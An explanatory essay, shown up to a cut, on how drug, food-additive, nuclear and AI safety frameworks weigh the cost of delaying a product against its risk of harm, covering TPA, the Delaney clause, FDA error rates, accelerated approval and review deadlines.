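# How safety frameworks weigh the cost of delay against the risk of harm

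## What the cost of delay is and how rules can count it

The cost of delay is the benefit people lose when a product or technology comes into use later than it could have. Regulators who license medicines, chemicals and reactors impose this cost whenever they ask for more evidence, and so do AI companies that hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. The delay may well be worth it, since it can also keep a harmful product off the market. Safety frameworks (the laws, licensing rules and company policies that govern these decisions) differ in whether they let decision-makers consider this loss.

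On 29 May 1987 an advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected TPA, a genetically engineered drug that dissolves the blood clots behind many heart attacks. The panel objected that the maker, Genentech, had not proved that patients lived longer once the drug had dissolved their clots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rejection of Genentech's Heart Drug Surprises Biotechnology Investors* (1987). The FDA approved TPA on 13 November, five and a half months later. Its commissioner called the drug a "major advance" against heart attacks, which struck 1.25 million Americans a year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Genentech Calls Approval by FDA of Heart Drug Biotech 'Endorsement'*. At that rate, more than half a million Americans had a heart attack during the wait, though only those who reached a hospital within a few hours could have benefited from the drug.

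The panel could have made either of two kinds of error. A wrongful approval, which statisticians call a false positive or type I error, lets through something that does more harm than good. The panel would have made this error if it had backed a drug that dissolved clots but left patients worse off. A wrongful refusal, or false negative or type II error, blocks or delays something that does more good than harm.

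TPA's later record suggests that refusing it was wrong. In a trial of 41,000 patients, 30-day survival was one percentage point higher with TPA than with streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug at less than a tenth of the price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Stock Falls After Journal Questions Drug's Value*. How much patients lost by waiting for TPA depends on what doctors could use in the meantime. The FDA approved intravenous streptokinase for heart attacks in the same month as TPA, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet noted. Where doctors were already giving streptokinase, the wait lowered patients' survival by about one percentage point, but elsewhere patients lost the whole difference between TPA and no clot-dissolver.

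None of this makes the panel's reasoning bad. A refusal can turn out to be wrong and still have been the right decision on the evidence available that day. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the FDA from a free-market campaign group, asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. The question is fair, but it depends on knowledge that only the review produced. On the day of a refusal, nobody knows which drugs under review are good, so any estimate of the cost of delay has to start from the probability that a drug is good.

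### Losses that are not the cost of delay

Investors in 1987 worried about Genentech's sales, which analysts expected the setback to reduce by as much as $350 million. The analyst whom the Los Angeles Times quoted on the figure attributed it to lower prices over five years as competitors caught up. Lower prices hurt Genentech's shareholders but help whoever pays the hospital bill. Lost company revenue is therefore a poor guide to the cost of delay and can even move in the opposite direction. Adding lost revenue to the cost of delay also counts some value twice, because what patients pay for a drug is part of what the drug is worth to them.

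Compliance cost is what a firm spends on trials, paperwork or a changed recipe to meet a rule. When the FDA (2025) revoked its authorisation of the food dye Red No. 3, it gave food manufacturers until January 2027 and drug manufacturers until January 2028 to reformulate. Those firms bear a compliance cost even if no customer has to wait for a product.

### The formula

Four quantities determine the expected cost of a delay, C:

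C = p × b × m × s

Here p is the probability that the product does more good than harm, and b is the benefit per month of use if it does. m is the number of months the decision actually delays use, and s is the share of the benefit that nobody recovers later and no substitute supplies.

Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of being good, in which case it would save 500 life-years a month (a life-year is one year of life for one person). If a regulator holds it back for six months and four-fifths of the benefit from those months is never recovered, the expected cost of the delay is 0.6 × 500 × 6 × 0.8 = 1,440 life-years.

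The last two terms, m and s, are easy to overlook. Genentech had begun manufacturing TPA and had hired about 100 sales staff, but it did not plan to start selling the drug until later that summer, so m was probably smaller than the full five and a half calendar months. As for s, someone who died of a heart attack in July 1987 got nothing from an approval in November. A patient who waits six months for a better hearing aid loses six months of better hearing but keeps the rest. For benefits that arrive later but in full, s is close to zero.

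Published estimates tend to multiply fewer factors. *Impact of Market Access Delays on Time to Patient Access*, a study of cancer medicines in Europe and Canada, multiplies the number of new patients by the survival benefit and by the time between marketing approval and public reimbursement. Leaving out p is defensible there because a regulator had already judged the drugs, but it is harder to defend for the years before approval. In *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, Stewart and colleagues (2018) estimated that each year cut from a cancer drug's path to approval would save a median of 79,920 life-years worldwide. They used 27 trials that had documented better survival, which amounts to setting p at 1, although they acknowledge that many experimental drugs prove ineffective. Setting both p and s at 1 raises the total in the worked example from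 1,440 life-years to 3,000.

The formula also leaves out the harm that delay can prevent. In the same example, there is a 40% chance that the drug is bad. If a bad drug would destroy h life-years a month, waiting six months avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 6 × h, or 2.4h life-years. This equals the expected loss from delaying a good drug when h is 600. Below that, waiting loses more life-years than it saves, unless the regulator learns something from the wait.

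### The risk on the other side

How large the harm looks depends on the comparison. Absolute risk is the total risk that a product poses, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk that it adds, given what others already offer or soon will. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that AI developers measure marginal risk from several baselines, among them unaided human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. A new model may add a lot of risk compared with the technology of 2023 but almost none compared with the riskiest model already on sale. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of developers' safety policies, found that the policies were inconsistent in saying which baseline they meant. Stating the added risk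 as a percentage can also mislead. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so the increase should be given as a number of deaths.

If a rival already sells something similar, a new product's marginal risk is lower, but delaying it also forgoes less benefit, because the rival's customers already have most of that benefit and s in the formula is small. A company that takes competitors into account when it estimates the risk, but not when it estimates the benefits, overstates the case for release.

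Tail risk, a very large harm with a low or poorly known probability, is the hardest thing to set against a figure like 1,440 life-years. Take a harm of 200 million life-years. At a probability of one in 100,000 the expected loss is 2,000 life-years, and the delay is worth its cost. At one in a million the expected loss is 200, and it is not. Everything turns on a factor of ten in a number that nobody can observe. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that historical data on such risks are sparse or absent, so that analysts may have to fall back on the judgement of experts, a method whose limits for advanced AI remain underexplored. Waiting for better data has its own difficulty. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that well-grounded figures on AI-assisted weapons might be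 out of reach until AI systems that clearly pose the danger exist. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

### Five ways a rule can treat the cost

A rule can forbid the decision-maker to weigh the cost, as the Delaney clause in US food law does for food additives that cause cancer. In 2018 the FDA withdrew its authorisation of certain synthetic flavourings under the clause, even though the agency considered them safe in the amounts people eat, according to FDLI's *Food Additive Reform*.

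Other rules set a threshold of acceptable risk without counting the cost of refusal. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, a limit that Ziosi and colleagues cite as typical of safety-critical industries. An aircraft with unusually large benefits gets no allowance. The regulator must have weighed benefits when it chose the number, since a limit of one in a trillion would have kept most aircraft on the ground, but it does not weigh them again for each aircraft. British nuclear regulation is less strict in form. A risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which takes into account the cost of further safeguards.

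A regulator can also lower the standard of proof, which lets a product through at a smaller p. The FDA's accelerated approval, for instance, admits some cancer drugs on a stand-in measure such as tumour shrinkage before anyone has shown that patients live longer. The legislature can instead set a deadline, which limits m without changing the other terms. The section of the US statute that contains the Delaney clause for food additives, as reproduced by Justia, requires the agency to decide on a petition within 90 days of filing, or within 180 if it extends the period. The effect of a deadline depends on the default rule, meaning what happens if the agency does nothing.

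The remaining option is a balancing duty, which requires the decision-maker to weigh the benefits of an activity, or the costs of restricting it, against its risks. Meta's 2025 safety framework includes a version of this duty. Williams and colleagues report that, under the framework, the company considers potential benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release AI models below its "critical" threshold. Such combinations of a threshold with balancing below it are common.

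### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause leaves about as little room as a rule can for weighing risks against benefits. Congress put one version into the law on food additives in 1958 and another into the law on colour additives in 1960. Once the FDA finds that an additive causes cancer in people or animals, the agency must treat it as unsafe, no matter how small the risk or how valuable the additive.

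In 1986 the FDA tried to soften this. It had found that two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a scientific panel put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The agency allowed both, on the principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles. It also proposed to exempt any lifetime risk below one in a million, which is about the risk from eating one peanut with the permitted level of mould toxin every 250 days. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that the clause has no exception for trivial risks.

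The judges suggested why Congress might have wanted such a rigid rule. The secretary of health had testified that no one could say what dose of a carcinogen was safe, so officials would have had no basis for using discretion. Many legislators also thought a ban would sacrifice very little. Congressman James Delaney said of colour additives, "They have no value at all, except so-called eye appeal." In the formula's terms, Congress had estimated b once, for all dyes, and put it close to zero. On that estimate, an absolute ban is reasonable and saves a great deal of argument. The estimate was open to dispute, because a witness had pointed out that colours help patients tell their pills apart. It also does not apply to food in general, and the D.C. Circuit remarked that the sponsors of the food-additive clause could not have thought it trivial to ban parts of the American diet.

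The court also described how the ban could defeat its own purpose by making customers less safe. The law tolerates small risks from dyes that are toxic but do not cause cancer, so a manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million may switch to a toxic one with a risk of one in 10 million. As far as the judges could tell, no one had pointed this out to Congress.

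Congress had meant to correct any mistakes itself, and in 1987 the court suggested that it may be time for Congress to do so. The colour clause was still in force in January 2025, when the FDA revoked the authorisation of Red No. 3 "as a matter of law". The dye had caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and the agency said the available science did not support claims of a risk to people.

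Rules that count the cost of delay raise two questions. The first is whether counting it biases decisions towards release. It plausibly could, because a developer can usually put a number on the benefits of its product, while nobody can put a firm number on a tail risk. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. But a rule that leaves out the cost of delay in effect sets it at zero, which is defensible for lipstick dyes but a poor estimate for heart drugs. The second question is how to count the cost well, since leaving out two of the formula's four terms changes the result from 1,440 life-years to 3,000.

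## Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal in drug regulation

Regulators who demand stronger evidence for new drugs keep more bad drugs off the market but also hold back more good ones. Any standard of proof therefore implies how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one wrongful approval, even if nobody has stated the number.

Let C1 be the cost of a wrongful approval, C2 the cost of a wrongful refusal and p, as before, the probability that the drug does more good than harm. Approving the drug is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of approval is (1 − p) × C1. The expected cost of refusal is p × C2. Approval is the better choice when

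p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives p × (C1 + C2) > C1, or

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a wrongful approval does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does 4. The threshold for approval is then a 20% chance that the drug is good. The regulator should approve a drug with a 30% chance, even though it will probably disappoint, because the expected harm is 0.7 units from approval and 1.2 from refusal. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. A regulator who insists on 95% certainty is acting as if a wrongful approval were 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

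In the earlier example, a month's delay lost 400 life-years if the drug was good. The rule gives the same break-even harm as before, 600 life-years a month, because 600/(600 + 400) equals the drug's 60% chance of being good.

C2 depends on what the company does after a refusal. If the company abandons the drug, patients lose all of its benefit. If the company runs another trial and succeeds, they lose only the benefit from the intervening months, which is b × m × s in the formula for the cost of delay. The harm from a wrongful approval may also be smaller, because the same trial could expose a bad drug and limit its time on the market.

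### What a 2.5% error rate means

The FDA usually looks at whether a trial's result would be surprising if the drug had no effect, rather than estimating p. By convention, a drug with no effect should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing, which statisticians call the type I error rate. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes this limit as the default for trials with a conventional statistical plan. A trial's power is the chance that an effective drug passes, and companies usually aim for 80% or 90%.

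The chance that an approved drug is useless depends not only on the 2.5% error rate but also on how many useless drugs enter trials. *Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) gives an example with an error rate of 5% and power of 80%. If one drug in five works, then out of 100 drugs, 16 of the 20 good ones pass and so do four of the 80 useless ones, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If only one drug in ten works, the share rises to 36%. At the conventional 2.5%, the same arithmetic gives about 11% and 22% respectively.

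A fixed error rate thus produces a different p in every field of medicine, and it does not depend on C1 or C2. A better method is to choose the trial design that minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) reports that this idea is more than 60 years old, but that drug developers hardly used it until recently. The review contrasts a disease that always kills, where missing a good drug may be the worse error, with high blood pressure, where doctors already have many drugs to choose from.

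### Error rates fitted to the disease

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is the best-known attempt to calculate the weights. They looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm to patients for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, the best false-positive rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional rate is too lax.

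*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), the working-paper version by Montazerhodjat and Lo, gives the inputs. C2 per patient is the severity of the disease, from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Montazerhodjat and Lo added the deaths from a disease in 2010 to the years people lived with disability from it, weighted by how disabling it was, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. C1 per patient is the same measure for the adverse effects of medical treatment, and they used 0.07 for every drug. They assumed each drug had a 50% chance of working, and that a drug that did not work still had side effects.

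The model also includes the cost of delay. Each additional patient per arm makes the trial longer, and if the drug works, everyone with the disease waits longer for it. The model sets the loss from this delay at 0.004% of the total loss from a wrongful refusal per patient in each arm, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm incurs 4% of that loss. Larger trials lead to fewer errors, and the best size is the point at which the reduction in errors from adding another patient no longer justifies the longer wait.

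The table below shows the results for six of the diseases. The last column shows how likely a drug must be to work, after the trial, for approval, calculated from the severity scores as C1/(C1 + C2).

| Disease | Severity | Optimal error rate | Patients per arm | Probability needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 13% |
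| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 | 28% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 | 37% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 | 58% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 58% |

On these figures, regulators should approve a pancreatic cancer drug even if its trial leaves a 91% chance that it does nothing except cause side effects. Few approved drugs would be that doubtful, because most would comfortably exceed the minimum evidence required. If half of all candidates are effective, about 22% of approved pancreatic cancer drugs would be useless.

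Trials for deadly diseases are also smaller in the table. When refusing a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a bad one, it makes sense to accept a less certain result sooner.

### How far to trust the numbers

The results depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising this probability to 60% increases the optimal error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, which would let through more than half of the ineffective drugs. If only one candidate in ten works, the formula in their appendix gives about 4%. Someone pessimistic about pancreatic cancer research could therefore accept the rest of the model and end up close to the present convention.

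The severity weights raise a different problem. A score of 0.71 measures the health that patients lose to the disease under existing treatments, and the model counts all of that loss as the harm of refusing a drug that works, even though few cancer drugs are cures. If a drug would restore a tenth of the lost health, C2 is about the same size as C1, and the optimal error rate again falls to about 4%. The formula in the previous section avoids this error because b is the benefit of the product, not the size of the problem it addresses.

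An average score for a disease also hides differences among patients. Prostate cancer scores as low as diabetes because many men live with it for years, but it is much more severe once it has spread to the bones. Using a single score for the disease would hold a drug for men at that stage to a stricter standard than the FDA uses now. The economists acknowledged this problem and explained that the burden-of-disease data did not yet divide cancers into finer categories.

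However, 0.07 is an average for all medical treatment, and many cancer drugs are harsher. The figure also leaves out the harm of false hope. Dying patients who take a useless drug may spend some of their last weeks in hospital or miss a trial of something better, and their families may spend a lot of money on it. Some patients would gladly accept all this for a small chance of benefit, so the harm is hard to put on a common scale. But it would have to be very large to justify the usual error rate. Doubling C1 lowers the optimal error rate for pancreatic cancer to about 13%, which is still five times the usual rate.

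The model also treats the supply of drugs as fixed. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) notes that companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidates for every drug that reaches the last stage of trials, and that a lax standard could bring many of them back. If a trial costs $100 million and the error rate is 27.9%, a company can expect to profit from testing a drug it knows to be useless whenever approval would be worth more than about $360 million. At an error rate of 2.5%, approval would have to be worth more than $4 billion. The paper recommends setting the error rate at roughly a quarter of the ratio of the trial's cost to the revenue from approval, which should keep false approvals below 25% of all approvals.

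This objection is serious because it means that p falls as the standard of proof falls. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) suggests that the FDA might relax the threshold for less lucrative drugs, since their makers have less reason to gamble. A drug for a rare and fatal disease might qualify for a lower threshold on both severity and low revenue, at least if its price is modest. A potential blockbuster for pancreatic cancer would qualify on severity alone.

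Early approval can also make it harder to gather the evidence that would correct a mistaken approval. Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, fewer of them will join a trial in which half the participants receive a placebo. The model includes only one decision at the end of one trial, so it omits the value of what doctors would have learned from a later trial. The FDA has dealt with this problem for more than 30 years.

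### What the FDA weighs

In 2012 Congress required the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing the benefits and risks of new drugs, but specified that the framework would not change the criteria for approval. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency uses it. Reviewers fill in a table with rows for the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. In each row they record the evidence, its uncertainties, and their conclusions, and then they write an overall assessment.

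The table does not include C1 or C2. The FDA describes the assessment as "a qualitative, subjective judgment", and companies may submit calculations, but these do not determine the outcome. Still, the judgment shifts in the direction the threshold rule implies. The FDA will accept more risk when patients have no other treatment, and less when safer treatments exist or when the drug is for healthy people, as many preventive medicines are. For serious diseases with unmet needs, it may also accept more uncertainty, including smaller trials when the disease is rare.

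This flexibility has limits. Whatever the disease, the company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and patients' willingness to take risks cannot make up for a lack of it. The FDA may also refuse a drug that some patients would accept if it expects the drug to do more harm than good among patients as a whole and nobody can tell in advance who would benefit. American drug law thus sets a threshold for effectiveness and requires the FDA to weigh risks against benefits when it judges safety.

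Delay has no row in the framework. The guidance gives dozens of examples of things reviewers might consider, and several bear on terms in the formula for the cost of delay, such as the severity of the disease (which bears on b) and existing treatments (which bear on s). None of the examples is the time another trial would take, or the number of patients who would die or get worse while it ran. The list is only illustrative, so reviewers can consider delay, but a reviewer who asks for another two-year trial does not have to estimate the harm the delay would cause.

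### Approval on surrogate measures

When the FDA has taken delay into account, it has mostly done so by creating faster routes to approval. The most important is accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992, when AIDS patients were dying faster than trials could finish. This route allows approval based on a surrogate, a stand-in measure that must be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The drug must be for a serious disease, and the company must run a confirmatory trial afterwards. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug. Accelerated approval therefore accepts a lower probability that a drug works in order to reduce the harm from delay.

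The share of accelerated approvals that prove beneficial depends on what counts as a benefit. *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (2018), by Beaver and colleagues at the FDA, reviewed 93 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs and found that later trials had verified a benefit in 51 cases (55%) and that five approvals had been withdrawn. *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2019), by Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, examined the confirmatory trials and found longer overall survival in only 19 of 93 cases (20%). In another 19, the company had confirmed the benefit with the same surrogate measure used to win approval, which does little to show whether that surrogate reliably predicts clinical benefit.

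*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Twenty (43%) led to a confirmed improvement in survival or quality of life, 19 did not, and seven had no result yet. The FDA had converted 63% of the 46 to regular approval, in many cases because the drug delayed tumour growth.

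Under the threshold rule, a success rate of 43% is good enough whenever a wrongful approval does less than about three-quarters as much harm as a wrongful refusal, although critics often treat that rate as a failure. For people with fatal cancers and no other options, the ratio may be far lower than three-quarters. The 43% is also a minimum, since some of the seven unfinished cases may succeed. A trial can also miss a real gain in survival if patients in the comparison group switch to the drug when their cancer grows. The stronger criticism is that mistakes take too long to correct, because C1 grows with every year that a useless drug stays on sale.

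Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for 12 years after the FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. Once it was approved, American women could get the injections from their doctors, and the confirmatory trial ended up recruiting most of its participants abroad. The trial found in 2019 that the drug did not work, but Makena did not leave the market until 2023. By then, Congress had given the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Both changes lower C1, which makes early approval safer without asking patients to wait for more evidence.

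### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful pivotal trials, the large late-stage studies used to justify an approval. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner and the head of its centre for biological products announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the FDA would now normally accept one sound trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs.

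They argue for the change partly because they expect it to bring drugs to market faster. A pivotal trial can take years and costs between $30 million and $150 million. They also note that a drug with no effect has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But they argue that this protection mattered more when companies barely understood the substances they tested, and that knowledge of biology now provides much of the assurance that a second trial used to.

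The argument is, in effect, that p is already high when a pivotal trial begins. If half of the candidates work and trials have 80% power, about 3% of the drugs that pass one trial are useless, so a second trial would remove few. If only one in ten works, 22% of those that pass are useless, and a second trial would cut that to less than 1%. Requiring a second trial also increases wrongful refusals, which the two officials did not mention. At 80% power, an effective drug has only a 64% chance of passing both trials, so wrongful refusals rise from 20 in every 100 effective drugs to 36.

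Prasad and Makary offered the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Deaths from the disease later fell so far that the effect is visible in national statistics. Imatinib supports approving drugs with enormous effects quickly, which hardly anyone disputes. Drugs with modest effects are harder to judge, because a lucky trial looks much like a real result. The two officials expect a "surge in drug development", and if it includes weaker candidates, p will fall. Under a one-trial standard, with trial costs at the low end of their range, testing a useless drug is a worthwhile gamble for a company once approval would bring in more than $1.2 billion. Prasad and Makary kept the right to ask for a second trial when the way a drug works is unclear, when the first trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome, or when it has flaws.

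The change is smaller in practice than it sounds. Congress had allowed approval based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes, and more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan (2026) examined all new drugs from 2016 to 2024 in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* and found that, since 2017, approvals had most often been based on one study. He warned that the trend raises concerns about the strength of the evidence, even if it gets drugs to patients sooner.

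The policy also has modest legal standing. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the announcement as an opinion piece that signals a new default. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. By December 2026 the industry was nonetheless planning around it. Clinical Supply Leader's trade column *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* advises companies on how to supply drugs for a one-trial approval.

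The FDA (2026) also cited delay as the reason for a set of procedural changes in June 2026. It clarified which manufacturing data companies need before they first test a drug in people, and estimated that companies that submit only those data can save six to 12 months. These time savings are the easiest to defend because, if the omitted paperwork was unnecessary, they reduce m without lowering the standard of proof.

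### Writing the two errors into a trial

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, coming closer than before to endorsing the kind of calculation that Isakov and colleagues had made. These methods start from a probability based on earlier evidence (the prior) and update it with the results of the trial. A Bayesian trial can report the probability that the drug works, which is the p in the threshold rule, instead of how surprising the data would be if the drug did nothing.

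The FDA lists several ways to set the minimum probability that a drug works required for approval. A company can set this threshold so that the error rate stays at 2.5%, as under the old standard. It can also agree with the agency on a probability that seems high enough for the disease. The draft mentions a drug with a 98% chance of working, and a regulator who required that probability would be treating a wrongful approval as 49 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Finally, a company can propose a rule that minimises the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and failing to approve effective ones. If failing to approve an effective drug counted as four times as bad as approving an ineffective one, this rule would set the threshold at 20%.

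The draft lists the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments as factors that such a rule might reflect. It gives companies no method for measuring either loss, and its passage on the subject does not mention the time patients spend waiting. The FDA marked the draft as not for implementation and invited comments for 60 days, and even the final version will be non-binding.

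In their March 2026 commentary *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the draft and called its treatment of error rates a major break with the past. The agency no longer insists on controlling the type I error rate when a trial draws on substantial earlier evidence. The statisticians warn that companies may choose favourable priors, and the pancreatic cancer figures show how much such a prior can affect a result. They recommend that companies state the prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the result. The FDA suggests that a sceptical prior may be appropriate where several closely related drugs have already failed, though it notes that this has not been standard practice.

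Gelman and colleagues want the FDA to use the same methods in its decisions. They cite a survey of 912 applications, which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning and sometimes approved a drug on a second review because it had reinterpreted the old evidence. Explicit values for C1 and C2 would at least make such changes visible.

### Peltzman and the drug lag

All of these reforms loosen a system that dates from 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe, and Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The older law required only evidence of safety, but an FDA reviewer had been able to use that requirement to keep thalidomide off the American market.

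The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the new rules had cost Americans more than they saved. New drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before 1962 to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been under the old rules, valued the missing ones by what buyers would have been willing to pay, and subtracted the money that people no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. He concluded that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all American spending on medicines.

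Defenders of the FDA replied that new drugs were becoming rarer everywhere. American introductions had begun to fall before 1962, and companies around the world became more cautious after thalidomide. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this explanation in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This evidence suggests that Peltzman overstated the law's effect but was right that it was large. The requirement to prove effectiveness may not account for all of that effect, because the 1962 law also ended the automatic approval of drugs that the FDA had not objected to in time.

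Peltzman's method of valuing drugs by what buyers will pay is harder to defend. That price depends on what buyers and their doctors believe about a drug, and Congress had acted because it thought those beliefs were unreliable. The FDA's review of older medicines supports Congress on this point. By 1984 the agency had ruled 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. If sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works, they cannot be used to measure how much patients lost when fewer drugs reached the market or gained when ineffective ones left it.

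In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared approval dates and showed that many drugs had reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, a gap that became known as the drug lag. This is better evidence than a count of missing drugs because it concerns real products that doctors used and could assess. But counting every month of lag as a loss assumes that all the drugs were good. Britain also got practolol, a heart drug that went on sale there in 1970 and damaged the eyes or abdominal lining of hundreds of patients before its maker withdrew it. The FDA never approved practolol, so in this case the lag benefited American patients.

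## Deadlines, waiting periods and automatic approval

A legislature can shorten the drug lag by giving the regulator a deadline, without estimating the harm from each month of delay. The deadline still implicitly weighs that harm against the benefit of further review. In the earlier example, each month of delay meant an expected loss of 240 life-years, so stopping the review after six months makes sense only if a seventh month would prevent less harm than that. For a drug that promised ten times the benefit, the loss would be 2,400 life-years a month and the best deadline would probably be shorter, but a fixed deadline sets the same limit for both drugs.

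Time limits differ in what happens when they expire. An official who misses a target date faces embarrassment at most. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines a binding deadline as a target date with a penalty for missing it. Under approval by default, the product goes ahead unless the regulator objects in time. All three rules protect the public from slow regulators. A minimum waiting period protects against haste, because nobody may act before it ends, however good the evidence looks. Anthropic, for example, has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

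### The user-fee deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the drug industry, patient groups, Congress and the FDA. Companies would pay the FDA fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to decide 90% of applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which improve on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative, and 12 months for other new drugs. After Congress renewed the programme in 1997, the 12-month limit fell to 10.

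No law requires the FDA to meet these limits, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But they are binding deadlines in practice, because Congress has to renew the fees every few years and the FDA could have lost tens of millions of dollars for staff if it had kept missing its goals. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

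Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The 2001 average exceeds the limits because they apply to only one round of review. The FDA can meet its goal by sending an application back with a request for more evidence, and the company then needs time to respond.

The deadlines also affected the timing of FDA approvals. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and calculated how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. Under the six-month limit, approval of a priority drug was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. For other drugs, the approval rate peaked in the twelfth month when the limit was 12 months and in the tenth after the limit changed to 10. Reviews from before the deadlines show no such peaks. Since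 the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly caused it.

The deadline can explain the drop after it as well as the rise before it. A late decision doesn't count towards the 90% goal, whether it is a day late or six months late, so reviewers have less reason to hurry once they have missed the date.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether this last-minute rush let through more unsafe drugs. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They initially reported such problems for 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

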